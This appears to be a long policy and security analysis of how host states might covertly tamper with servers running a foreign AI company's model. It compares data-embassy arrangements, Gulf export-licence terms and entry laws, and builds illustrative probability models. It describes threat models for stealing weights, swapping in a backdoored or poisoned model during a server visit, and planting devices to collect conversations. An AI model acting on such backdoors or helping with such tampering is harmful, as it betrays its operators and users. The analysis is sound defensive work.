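None of these seven cases involves an AI server, and none involves an operator that altered a customer's server under a legal order. They can't establish that such an alteration has never happened, or even that nobody has ever reported one. If no such report existed, how much should that reassure Tern?

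How much the lack of public reports tells us about tampering depends on how likely each act is to become public. If each of *N* acts has the same chance *p* of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay secret is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten acts would all stay secret about 60% of the time, and a hundred would do so less than 1% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against widespread tampering but poor evidence against a few carefully chosen operations, and an agency interested in one company's weights might need only one.

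The calculation also overstates how much can be inferred from an absence of leaks, because secrets don't leak independently. Snowden's documents exposed many operations at once, and without him most of them might have stayed secret for much longer.

*p* is probably lower for tampering than for interception. The San Francisco room needed builders, cabling and regular repairs, and technicians in several cities noticed its side effects. Altering a server might take two officers and one engineer a single night. If disclosure is a crime, the engineer risks prison by talking. Colleagues who aren't bound to secrecy are unlikely to discover the change.

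Even if an operator discovered tampering, it might not count as a case of compelled tampering. If Tern found a strange circuit board in a server, it would not know whether the board came from the host state, a thief or someone who had opened the package in transit. It would also need to see the order to show that the law had compelled anyone. The inspector general's draft documents help from American companies, but much of that help began as voluntary cooperation.

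The recorded cases, including those in Uzbekistan and China, became public through American, British, German and Swedish companies, journalists or institutions. A purely local operator in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi has no foreign head office whose documents might leak, and its staff have fewer people they can safely tell. A shortage of cases from such places therefore shows little about how often agencies enter data centers there.

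Recorded cases may be scarce partly because agencies seldom need an operator's help to alter a machine. They often have easier options than tampering with a server in an operator's hall. They can copy traffic, demand stored data, break in over the network or intercept a delivery, and the last two involve no local employee who might talk. This would lower the risk from compelled access, but not necessarily the overall risk to Tern's weights.

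It is too early to infer much about AI servers in particular. Companies began renting large numbers of servers to run chatbots only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some of the largest foreign sites, such as Stargate UAE, are only now being finished. If tampering takes as long to become public as the taps in Frankfurt did, an operation from 2024 might not be revealed until 2030.

A lack of reports would mean more if tenants regularly took old servers apart and published what they found. Tern can't do this because it rents its machines, and the cloud provider takes them back when the contract ends.

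## Data embassies and export-licence conditions that limit the host state

Tern has little chance of finding out that officers have opened one of its servers, and no way to punish them if it does. Another government might have more success by persuading the host state to give up its right to enter, or by threatening to withhold something it wants. Some countries have tried persuasion through a data embassy, which is a data center, or part of one, that the host state agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. The United States can try threats in the Gulf, because states there want American AI chips and American law controls who may receive them.

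### Three grants of immunity

| Instrument | Whose data it covers | Does it keep officials out? | Who could enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement, 2017 | The Estonian state's | Yes, except in emergencies | Estonia, through arbitration | In use |
| Bahrain's cloud law, 2018 | Foreign governments' and companies' | No | Bahraini courts | In force, but depends on further regulations |
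| Saudi draft law: private hub | A foreign government's | Probably | That government, under its treaty with Saudi Arabia | Not enacted as of May 2026 |
| Saudi draft law: extended hub | An approved operator's and its customers' | Unclear | The same | The same |
| Saudi draft law: virtual hub | Foreign customers' of a Saudi-registered provider | Apparently not | Presumably Saudi courts | The same |

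### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

In June 2017, Estonia signed an agreement to keep data and systems in a data center in Luxembourg, so that its government could keep running if an attack wiped out its main servers at home. OECD OPSI reports that the Luxembourg government owns the data center. The agreement's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Estonia was using the site by 2020, according to *Diplomatic immunity for data* by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company.

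Article 3 of the data embassy agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg makes the premises inviolable, so nobody may search them, requisition them or seize them to satisfy a court judgment. No Luxembourg official may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. This rule covers any "person exercising any public authority", which would include an intelligence officer. The servers that Estonia installs are also immune from legal process, and the data on them count as Estonian state archives.

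The one exception is a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety, when Luxembourg may presume that Estonia approves of the entry. An agency looking for a pretext would probably try this exception first, though a false alarm would hardly explain several hours of unsupervised access to a server rack. The agreement doesn't require Luxembourg to report such an entry afterwards.

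Luxembourg's government told parliament that Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic relations, does not apply to it. Estonia had sought a separate agreement because it wasn't sure that the convention would protect a server room. According to Laura Kask, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, it didn't want to be the first to find out in court. The agreement doesn't go as far as Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, suggested when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

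The agreement also gives people no immunity. Luxembourg's police can't enter the room to question an Estonian engineer, but they could stop her on the street outside.

If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. If the two countries hadn't appointed the arbitrators within three months, either could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint them. But the ruling would come long after any intelligence officers who had entered the data center had left. Luxembourg also provides the building, so its own employees presumably control the power and the outer doors. Estonia's main protection is probably that Luxembourg is an ally that wants to market itself as a trustworthy place for data and has little to gain from Estonia's records.

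Either country can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice. When it ends, Luxembourg must hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative.

None of these protections apply to Tern, because the agreement covers only equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores. To get the same protection, Canada would have to negotiate its own treaty and own Tern's servers.

### Bahrain's cloud law

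Bahrain's law does cover private companies. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) places a foreign customer's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home country. If Tern rented servers from a cloud provider in Bahrain, only Canadian courts and authorities could order the provider to disclose Tern's content. Content includes software and data the customer uploads, whatever its users send, and the results the system computes, so it would cover the weights, the conversations and the chatbot's answers.

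The decree doesn't mention buildings or machines, so Bahraini officers could enter the hall on other grounds, such as a case against a different tenant. If they copied Tern's weights while there, Tern could argue that they had exercised jurisdiction that Bahrain had given up. It would have to argue this in a Bahraini court, because the decree gives Canada no right to bring a claim and sets no penalty for officials who ignore it.

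The protection also applies only after Bahrain's Council of Ministers designates both the foreign country and the data center in a published regulation. The Council can withdraw a designation, after which the protection lasts another 120 days. The decree is still law, and the Ministry of Legal Affairs' text, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), includes amendments up to July 2024. Before relying on the protection, Tern should ask the provider for the regulation that names Canada and the regulation that names the data center.

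Tern would also need a contract for cloud services, because those are what the decree applies to. The decree defines them as network access to a shared pool of computing resources, so a company that brought its own servers and rented only floor space and power would probably not benefit.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025 and took comments for a month. In May 2026, the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still described it as not enacted. A hub could be a whole data center. It could also be a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

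A private hub is the closest to Estonia's arrangement. A foreign government would run it for its own use, under its own law and a treaty with Saudi Arabia. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) reports that the hub would have immunities like a diplomatic mission's and that its staff would have extensive privileges. Its staff would have more privileges than staff at the site in Luxembourg.

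In an extended hub, a private operator hosts services under the foreign country's law. This could suit Tern, but Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that the operator and the foreign country must each sign an agreement with the Saudi authority. Canada would therefore have to be willing to negotiate on behalf of Tern, a chatbot company. CMS also finds the draft unclear on whether extended hubs get the same immunities as private ones, so even with both agreements in place, Tern might not know whether officers could enter.

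A virtual hub would be the easiest type for Tern to join. A company registered in Saudi Arabia runs it, and each customer's content falls under the law of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia has designated that country. As in Bahrain, this mainly limits legal demands for data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Saudi Arabia would also keep a right to "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting the content could harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. A chatbot that answers questions about Gulf politics might well raise that concern. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes these powers as "emergency and oversight rights".

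The Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security. This is a serious weakness, since national security is the usual reason for wanting access. But ending an agreement would be visible, so a service that wanted to open a server secretly would have no reason to request the termination.

A well-drafted immunity makes an order to enter invalid, so the shift manager can lawfully refuse. But even a well-drafted one doesn't stop an officer from entering without an order or at the invitation of a state-linked owner. The host state would be deterred from such entry only if it expected consequences for being caught.

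### What the United States requires in the Gulf

The threat of losing chip exports could deter a host state from violating a data embassy. Analysts connected data embassies with chip exports from the start. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that they expected embassy status for foreign computer systems to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports of advanced AI chips need a licence. Washington can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring guards, background checks or inspections. Microsoft, for example, needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, according to The American Bazaar.

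Many exporters no longer do. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. It lets the following recipients in the UAE have advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
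- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise

The rule requires G42 and Core42 to apply again if they haven't become "U.S. companies" by that date, but it doesn't explain what becoming one would involve. Everyone else still needs a licence, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* criticizes press reports for suggesting that the requirement had gone altogether. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that approval also doesn't override bans on particular uses and users.

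The rule determines which operators are approved but sets no terms for physical security, staff vetting or audits at their data centers. BIS does, however, consider a company's compliance record before adding it to the list. The American companies may now import security equipment such as thermal cameras more easily. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods affected, which would give it about 50 fewer opportunities to attach conditions. It isn't clear whether conditions in earlier licences, such as Microsoft's, still apply to the chips those licences covered.

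Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees with critics of the change and thinks the new status will improve security. He could be right about smuggling, because a short list of known recipients is easier to watch, but it is less clear how the change would stop an Emirati officer from getting physical access to the servers.

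Saudi Arabia has no such list. In November 2026 a BIS rule restored the licence requirement for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Saudi Arabia is in one of them, the group that the United States restricts over missile technology. American operators there include Amazon's cloud business, which was due to launch its Saudi project in 2026, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

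The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also applies to data centers everywhere. Anyone supplying chips to a data center needs a licence if they know the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Operators must check who owns and controls their customers. This is the most detailed public duty on Gulf operators, but it concerns who rents the servers and doesn't address Tern's worry about who opens them.

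### Terms that remain secret

American export law generally keeps individual licences confidential. The public therefore can't tell who may touch the racks in a Riyadh data hall, who vets the staff, whether American inspectors may examine firmware, or whether, and how soon, the operator must report a visit by local officials.

Older rules suggest what Washington might ask for. In 2024 BIS created a scheme for approving foreign data centers in advance, so that suppliers could ship to them without individual licences. The host country had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This assurance binds the government as well as the company. Freifeld reported for Reuters that applicants would face a rigorous review of their safeguards against diversion and misuse. It is unclear whether any Gulf data center relies on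 the scheme today.

BIS can publish its export terms, as it has for some chips going to China. A rule in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires the recipient to screen customers and block unauthorized remote access. If BIS published similar terms for the Gulf, tenants could see what protection they were getting, but a local agency would also learn which precautions to expect.

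### How a breach would come to light

A BIS export control officer in the UAE works with the local authorities to monitor trade. An inspection might reveal that agents had removed a server, but, like any count of chips, it would not detect that they had copied a model. The officer also depends on cooperation from the government whose agents might be responsible.

The operator is therefore the most likely to reveal a visit, either because its licence requires a report or because an American employee tells head office. Former staff and American intelligence agencies might also reveal one. Seals and attestation could raise suspicion that someone had opened the server, but they wouldn't show who.

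BIS warned in the November rule that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for chips, downgrading their export status, or putting companies and individuals on its trade blacklist. It uses the blacklist over security concerns. Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the United States was about to add a Singapore company whose controlling shareholder is accused of spying for Beijing.

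These threats concern computing power that reaches China. The United States could use the same measures against a Gulf state that tampered with servers, but no published rule requires it to. The November rule removed the export category for AI model weights, created by an earlier rule that BIS never enforced. An agency that copied weights in Riyadh might therefore breach a secret licence condition but no published control on the weights.

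Washington also has political reasons for restraint. In the UAE rule, BIS cites the country's role as a defense partner and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. American officials might risk some of that to protect OpenAI's weights, but they would probably risk much less for a Canadian company's. The threat to withhold chips also weakens with each delivery, because Washington can withhold only future chips and those already installed keep working.

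### An officer with a valid order in Riyadh

Suppose Tern's hall is in Riyadh, and an American cloud provider runs its 120 racks under a BIS licence. Real licences are secret, but suppose this one bars anyone the provider hasn't vetted from touching the racks, and requires the provider to report any such access to BIS within 48 hours. A Saudi security officer arrives with a valid local order and wants three hours alone with one rack. The order forbids the staff to tell anyone. Obeying it would put the provider in breach of its licence, but if the shift manager refuses, both he and the provider break Saudi law.

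The data-center manager could refuse to let the officer in. If the order rests on the telecom law, the provider would risk a fine of up to about $6.7 million or suspension of the service. Under a security law, the manager might face detention, and the officer might come in anyway. The provider would then have a good defense in the United States, because it had tried to keep the officer out.

The manager could delay by calling head office, which could ask the American embassy to intervene. The call might break the secrecy duty, but it still seems the best first step, because Saudi officials who have to explain the visit to American diplomats may decide that one rack isn't worth the trouble. He might also shut the rack down before opening it, which would clear the weights from memory and leave the disks encrypted. Tern would see the outage, and the officer would probably call the shutdown obstruction.

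The provider could let him in and report the visit to BIS, which usually treats companies more leniently when they report their own violations. An American employee could make the report from the United States, beyond the reach of Saudi police, but the local staff would still be in Riyadh when the Saudi authorities found out. Tern might still learn nothing, because the report could be as confidential as the licence.

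The provider could also let him in and say nothing. It would face no penalty in Saudi Arabia, but in the United States the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil penalty of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also take away the company's right to export.

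The size of the civil penalty depends on what counts as the transaction. If each rack cost $3 million and the transaction were a single rack, a penalty of twice its value would be $6 million. That is slightly less than the maximum Saudi fine, so silence would be cheaper than paying that fine even if discovery were certain. If the transaction were all 120 racks, the penalty would be $720 million, and even a 1% chance of discovery would make silence more expensive on average. Suspension of the service in Saudi Arabia or loss of export rights in the United States would cost far more than most of these fines, so the provider's lawyers would probably worry about those first.

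The shift manager would worry more about the officer in front of him, who can have him arrested that afternoon, than about the American penalties, which fall mainly on the company, perhaps years later. The provider can make the manager's position easier by giving local staff no passwords and setting the racks to shut down when opened. He could then obey the order without handing over much.

In Abu Dhabi the provider would have even less reason to resist. If it were one of the eight approved American companies, it would need no licence for its chips, and the published rule doesn't limit who may enter the data hall. If state security took the server away, that transfer wouldn't require a licence either, because state security is a government agency that may receive such chips without one. Unless an older licence or an unpublished agreement sets other terms, the provider would risk an Emirati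 penalty if it refused, but apparently no American export penalty if it agreed.

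## How much the laws change the chance of tampering

The laws of eight host states compare as follows on the five questions.

| Host state | Who must comply | What agents may demand | Who approves | Secrecy | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | All organizations and citizens, with extra duties for network operators | Entry, use of buildings, installed equipment, technical support | Mostly the agencies themselves | Everyone must protect intelligence secrets | Fines; up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
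| Russia | Telecoms companies, hosting providers, owners of large networks | Standing access to traffic and records; other assistance | A judge for interception, but the operator never sees the approval | Operators must hide the FSB's methods | Fines; removal from the hosting register |
| UAE | Telecoms companies; companies with government investment (leaked law) | Inspection; a security office inside the company (leaked law) | The regulator; the security agency itself (leaked law) | No explicit duty known, but a cybercrime law may have that effect | Fine of up to 1 million dirhams |
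| Saudi Arabia | Licensed or registered providers | Inspection, copies of data, seizure of devices | The regulator's inspectors | None in the telecom law | Fine of up to 25 million riyals; suspension |
| Qatar | Telecoms companies | Whatever national security requires | Any security agency | None known | Possible loss of licence |
| United States | Communications and cloud companies, and most firms with access to their equipment | Help in collecting communications; help with secret searches | A court, yearly for Section 702 and each time for a search | Orders require it | Contempt, after a court order |
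| United Kingdom | Telecoms operators, broadly defined | Help in interfering with equipment | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Injunction |
| Australia | Online services with Australian users, and their suppliers | Technical help, including installing equipment | An agency head or two ministers | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Fine of about A$10 million |

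China's laws come closest to giving agents everything they would need to tamper with a server, because they combine entry, installation and help from staff. But the table doesn't show how much a law raises the risk, because a state may be able to get into a data center without such a law.

### Four things that have to happen

A host state that secretly tampers with one of Tern's servers in a given year has to get through four stages. It must want to do so enough to try (*i*, for intent). Its agents, or staff helping them, must then get control of the machine (*e*, for entry). The tampering must work (*s*, for success), and nobody who would tell Tern must find out (*u*, for undetected). If each letter stands for the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones, the yearly chance of undetected tampering is:

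*p* = *i* × *e* × *s* × *u*

A law mainly affects *e* and *u*. An order gets agents into the data center and a secrecy duty keeps the staff from talking about the visit afterwards, but neither makes an interposer work better.

Agents can get in by using the law, with chance *L*, or by covert or informal means, with chance *C*. Covert means include a break-in or a bribe, and informal ones include a favor from the owner. Agents fail only if both routes fail, so if the two are independent:

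*e* = 1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *C*)

If *L* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.1, for example, both routes fail 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time, so *e* is 0.64.

### Three cases with illustrative numbers

Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers here are illustrative, and the differences between the rows matter more than any single result. In every row *i* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5, so the state tries in one year out of five, and half of the attempts that reach a server succeed.

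| Operator | Law | *L* | *C* | *e* | *u* | *p* | Compared with no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.005 | – |
| Independent | Broad | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.058 | About 12 times |
| Independent | Narrow court orders | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 0.013 | Under 3 times |
| State-owned | None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.048 | – |
| State-owned | Broad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.076 | About 1.6 times |

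Suppose first that the company running Tern's hall has no ties to the state. Without a law, agents have to break in or bribe someone. They get in one time in ten, and half the time somebody notices and tells Tern. The yearly risk is one in 200. A broad law raises it to about one in 17. The law makes entry 6.4 times as likely, which accounts for most of the increase, and its secrecy duty makes the visit 1.8 times as likely to stay hidden.

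Under narrow court orders, a judge refuses most demands of this kind, or the agency expects a refusal and doesn't make them. Staff still have to keep quiet, but the operator's lawyers and a judge know about the order, so *u* rises only to 0.7.

If the state owns the data-center operator, intelligence services can often get physical access with a phone call, and the visit usually stays hidden even if no law requires secrecy. The risk of tampering is already 4.8% a year before any law applies, and a broad law adds 2.8 percentage points.

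These are yearly figures, and a tenant may stay longer. If the years were independent, a 5.8% yearly risk would come to about 26% over five years, compared with 2.5% for the independent operator without a law. These five-year figures are probably somewhat too high, because a state that had no interest in Tern last year is less likely to have one this year.

### Where a law adds most

The law raises the chance of entry by *e* − *C*, which equals *L*(1 − *C*). It helps agents only when informal means would have failed, which happens in nine cases out of ten when *C* is 0.1 and four out of ten when *C* is 0.6. A law therefore adds most where the operator would otherwise refuse. The wording of a statute matters a great deal for a foreign-owned data center in Shanghai or Riyadh, and much less for one owned by a close relative of the ruler.

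But a law that multiplies the risk by twelve doesn't necessarily leave the tenant worse off than one that multiplies it by less than two, because the starting risks can differ. In the table, a state-owned operator with no law is nearly as risky as an independent one under a broad law (4.8% against 5.8%). If Tern compared only the laws, it would think the state-owned site much safer. It should compare the total risk at each site, which depends on who owns the operator as well as what the law allows.

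### States that ignore their own laws

A skeptic might argue that these laws make little difference because a powerful agency does what it likes regardless. Carlsson (2025) comes close to this view of China in *Kinas underrättelselag*. She argues that people and companies there find it hard to refuse because of power relations and custom, not because of any statute. She also doesn't think a foreign passport protects people abroad, since the authorities can put pressure on them through relatives or property in China.

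Where the skeptic is right, *C* is already high and a broad law adds little. With *C* at 0.9 and the state-owned operator's other numbers, the law would raise *p* only from 0.072 to 0.086, or 1.2 times.

The skeptic's argument is less convincing for operators with foreign owners. Carlsson reads the Intelligence Law as binding a foreign company's business in China but not its parent abroad. The parent's lawyers can ask why officers were in the hall, and a local manager who cannot justify their presence might lose his job. A valid order gives him a strong justification and also protects the operator from a claim for breach of contract.

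States can also ignore the limits in their laws, which would make the case with narrow court orders too optimistic. If an agency were willing to go around the court, *C* might be 0.3 and *p* would be 0.026, about twice the figure in the table. There is some evidence that limits bind agencies, such as the fall in the NSA's monitoring when a court began to supervise it in 2007, but it is weak evidence for how an agency would treat one foreign company's server.

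### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

An agency may be able to steal Tern's weights without access to the data center, by hacking Tern's network or recruiting one of its engineers in Canada. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither data centers nor AI labs secure enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that states recruit insiders and run remote-hiring schemes, in which applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs.

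These other routes reduce the law's effect on the total risk. Suppose they give a 5% yearly chance of losing the weights, independently of anything that happens in the hall. With an independent operator and no law, the total chance is about 5.5%. With a broad law, it is about 10.5%. The law multiplies the risk of tampering by twelve but slightly less than doubles the risk of theft. For a company with poor network security, the host state's entry powers are probably not the first concern.

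The other routes may not always be easier, though. Someone who has hacked a server still has to get the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that a remote attacker must send a very large amount of data out of the data center, while a physical insider could put it on a USB drive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, also notes that files of about a terabyte are hard to move out covertly. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. If Tern adopted such a limit, physical access would become more attractive relative to hacking.

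In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that physical tampering takes far less effort than a complicated hack, even for a sophisticated adversary. They point out that short-term local contractors constantly swap servers in shared data centers, and that one of them could replace a part with an altered version. They also think this is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no costs or cases to support it.

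Instead of showing the shift manager a legal order, an agency could bribe the contract technician who already opens Tern's machines. But the technician may refuse and tell his employer, or take the money and talk later. An order that penalizes both refusal and disclosure reduces these risks. The agency might still prefer the bribe if an order would bring in the operator's lawyers, which is more likely in Virginia than in Shanghai.

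Cost comparisons can also mislead. RAND's 2024 report points out that states reuse their attack tools, so each further operation costs much less than the first. This applies to hacking tools and presumably to interposers too. An agency with both may choose mainly by which is less likely to be noticed, and a secrecy duty on the operator favors physical tampering in the data hall.

### Factors that affect one another

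The formula treats *L* and *C* as independent, but an operator that obeys every order may also do favors. *e* could be as low as the larger of *L* and *C*, if the cases where the legal and informal routes succeed overlap as much as possible, or as high as their sum, up to a maximum of 1, if they overlap as little as possible.

| Operator | Complete overlap | Independent routes | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
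| Independent, broad law | 10.8 times | 11.5 times | 12.6 times |
| State-owned, broad law | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

The gap between the two kinds of operator survives either way, so this assumption isn't doing much of the work.

Holding intent fixed is a bigger simplification. A law that makes entry cheap and quiet also makes it more tempting. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights describes a standard operation by a leading agency as roughly 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. The top countries can run more than 100 of these a year. If 100 operations were spread over 500 equally attractive targets, each target would have a 0.2 chance of facing one, which is the value of *i* used here. But a visit by two officers with a letter costs a tiny fraction of $10 million, so a broad law would let the agency try many more targets. If *i* rose to 0.3, *p* for the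 independent operator would be 0.086, or 17 times the figure without a law.

Technical success may also become more likely, because a duty to assist can give agents the operating-system control that TEE.fail needed. If this raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 and left *i* at 0.2, the law would multiply the risk by 16. Both changes together would multiply it by 24. The twelvefold figure may therefore be too low for a broad law. These adjustments would be smaller at a state-owned operator, because the staff would probably have helped anyway.

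A narrow law could instead reduce secret break-ins, because officers who can apply to a court may be less willing to risk their careers on one. If this cut *C* from 0.1 to 0.05, the risk under narrow court orders would be 0.010, only twice the risk with no law. In principle, such a law could even lower the risk, if it replaced enough secret break-ins with applications that a judge refused.

### What the tenant runs on the server

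Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) predicts that the risks will vary with the operator, the host country's alignment with the United States and the type of workload. In the formula, the workload mostly changes *i*.

The weights of a leading model are the obvious target. If Tern's model were mediocre, *i* might be 0.02, and the risk under a broad law would fall to about 0.6% a year, even if the law and the building stayed the same.

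If Tern runs an open model, its weights are not worth stealing, because anyone can download them. RAND says there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of such a model. But agents might still want to change how the model behaves. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but has a hidden backdoor that stops it from attacking targets carrying the adversary's markers. The paper lists poisoning a model's training data as one form of attack. If the server is already running, an agency could prepare an altered copy of the open model in its own laboratory and swap it in during the visit. Tern could catch this by comparing its files with the published ones, provided it can trust the machine that compares them.

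If the host state is more interested in user conversations, *i* might be 0.4. A device that collects them has to stay in place, so someone could find it in any month. If it has a 98% chance of staying undetected each month, it has a 78% chance of staying undetected for a year. Under a broad law with an independent operator, the yearly risk would be about 10%, which is higher than the risk to the weights even though the device is easier to find.

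An agency that can order the operator to hand over the logs has no reason to plant a device, so *i* for tampering would be much lower than 0.4 where such orders work. If Tern encrypts its logs and keeps the keys in Canada, the order yields nothing readable, and the agency then has a reason to plant a device. Encryption is still the right choice for Tern because it forces the agency to use a harder method, but it makes the law on physical access more important.

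### Protections that do not rely on local staff

Better locks and stricter guards lower *C* but hardly affect *L*. If they cut *C* from 0.1 to 0.02 at an independent operator with no law, the risk falls by 80%, from 0.005 to 0.001. Under a broad law, the same improvement lowers the risk by only 5%, from 0.058 to 0.055. A tenant in a country with broad entry powers would waste much of the money it spent on such measures, at least as a defense against the host state.

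Detection that Tern controls reduces the risk more. If cameras that send their footage abroad and visits from Tern's own engineer cut *u* from 0.9 to 0.6, the risk under a broad law falls by a third, to 0.038. It might fall further, because an agency that expects to be caught may not try to tamper.

Protection inside the chip acts on *s*, so it works however the agents got in. Thiergart and colleagues describe an AI chip that would protect its own memory even if the rest of the server were compromised or someone attacked the hardware. Data would enter and leave the chip encrypted. Current chips fall short of this, and new hardware features take years to develop, so Tern can't expect this protection on servers it rents next year.

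RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about what is possible now. It proposes purpose-built sites that would run finished models and resist attacks by the most advanced states, and says that proven technologies are enough to build them. The sites would strictly separate the parts of the system and use one-way data links. Because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

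Suppose protections like these cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.05. Under a broad law with an independent operator, the risk would fall to 0.0058, close to the 0.005 that an ordinary server faces with no law. The law would still multiply the risk by twelve, but from a much lower baseline. A value of 0.05 may be too low against a host state, because its officers can override restrictions on physical access. A design that erases its keys when someone opens it would resist them better than one that relies on keeping people out.

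### Published estimates and threat models

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *p* or of a law's effect on it. In August 2026, Brookings began a nine-month project to compare workloads and jurisdictions and assess how likely different threats are. The project's opening paper gives no probabilities.

The closest thing to an estimate is RAND's 2024 scoring of attacks on model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. They rated how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. A score roughly represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. It also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so it mixes part of *i* with *e* and *s*. The experts' views varied most on the scores that would matter most for a host state, which are those for the most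 capable attackers and for attacks outside ordinary cybersecurity, including physical access and human intelligence.

More importantly, most of that analysis assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret. RAND warns that companies will have "a significantly harder time securing their weights" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The warning supports the direction of the effect in the formula but doesn't show its size. It also concerns how states have behaved, which may not match what their laws allow.

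Other assessments are also qualitative. IAPS, with input from 21 experts, calls data centers outside the West "especially vulnerable", and *AI Integrity* rates insider threats as "moderately likely". Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their list of attack routes includes insiders and physical intrusion, but not a valid order from the host state.

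The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is little evidence about the effect of a law, because a law can increase tampering without making detected cases much more common. In the formula, the chance that tampering succeeds and then comes to light is *i* × *e* × *s* × (1 − *u*). For an independent operator, a broad law raises this chance only from 0.5% to 0.64% a year, while the chance of undetected tampering rises from 0.5% to 5.8%. For a state-owned operator, the chance of a detected case falls from 1.2% to 0.84%, because the secrecy duty hides more cases than the law adds.

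Suppose a hundred companies like Tern each rented from an independent operator for a year. The chance that no tampering came to light would be 61% with no law. It would be 53% with a broad law, even though about six of the companies would then have a secretly altered server.
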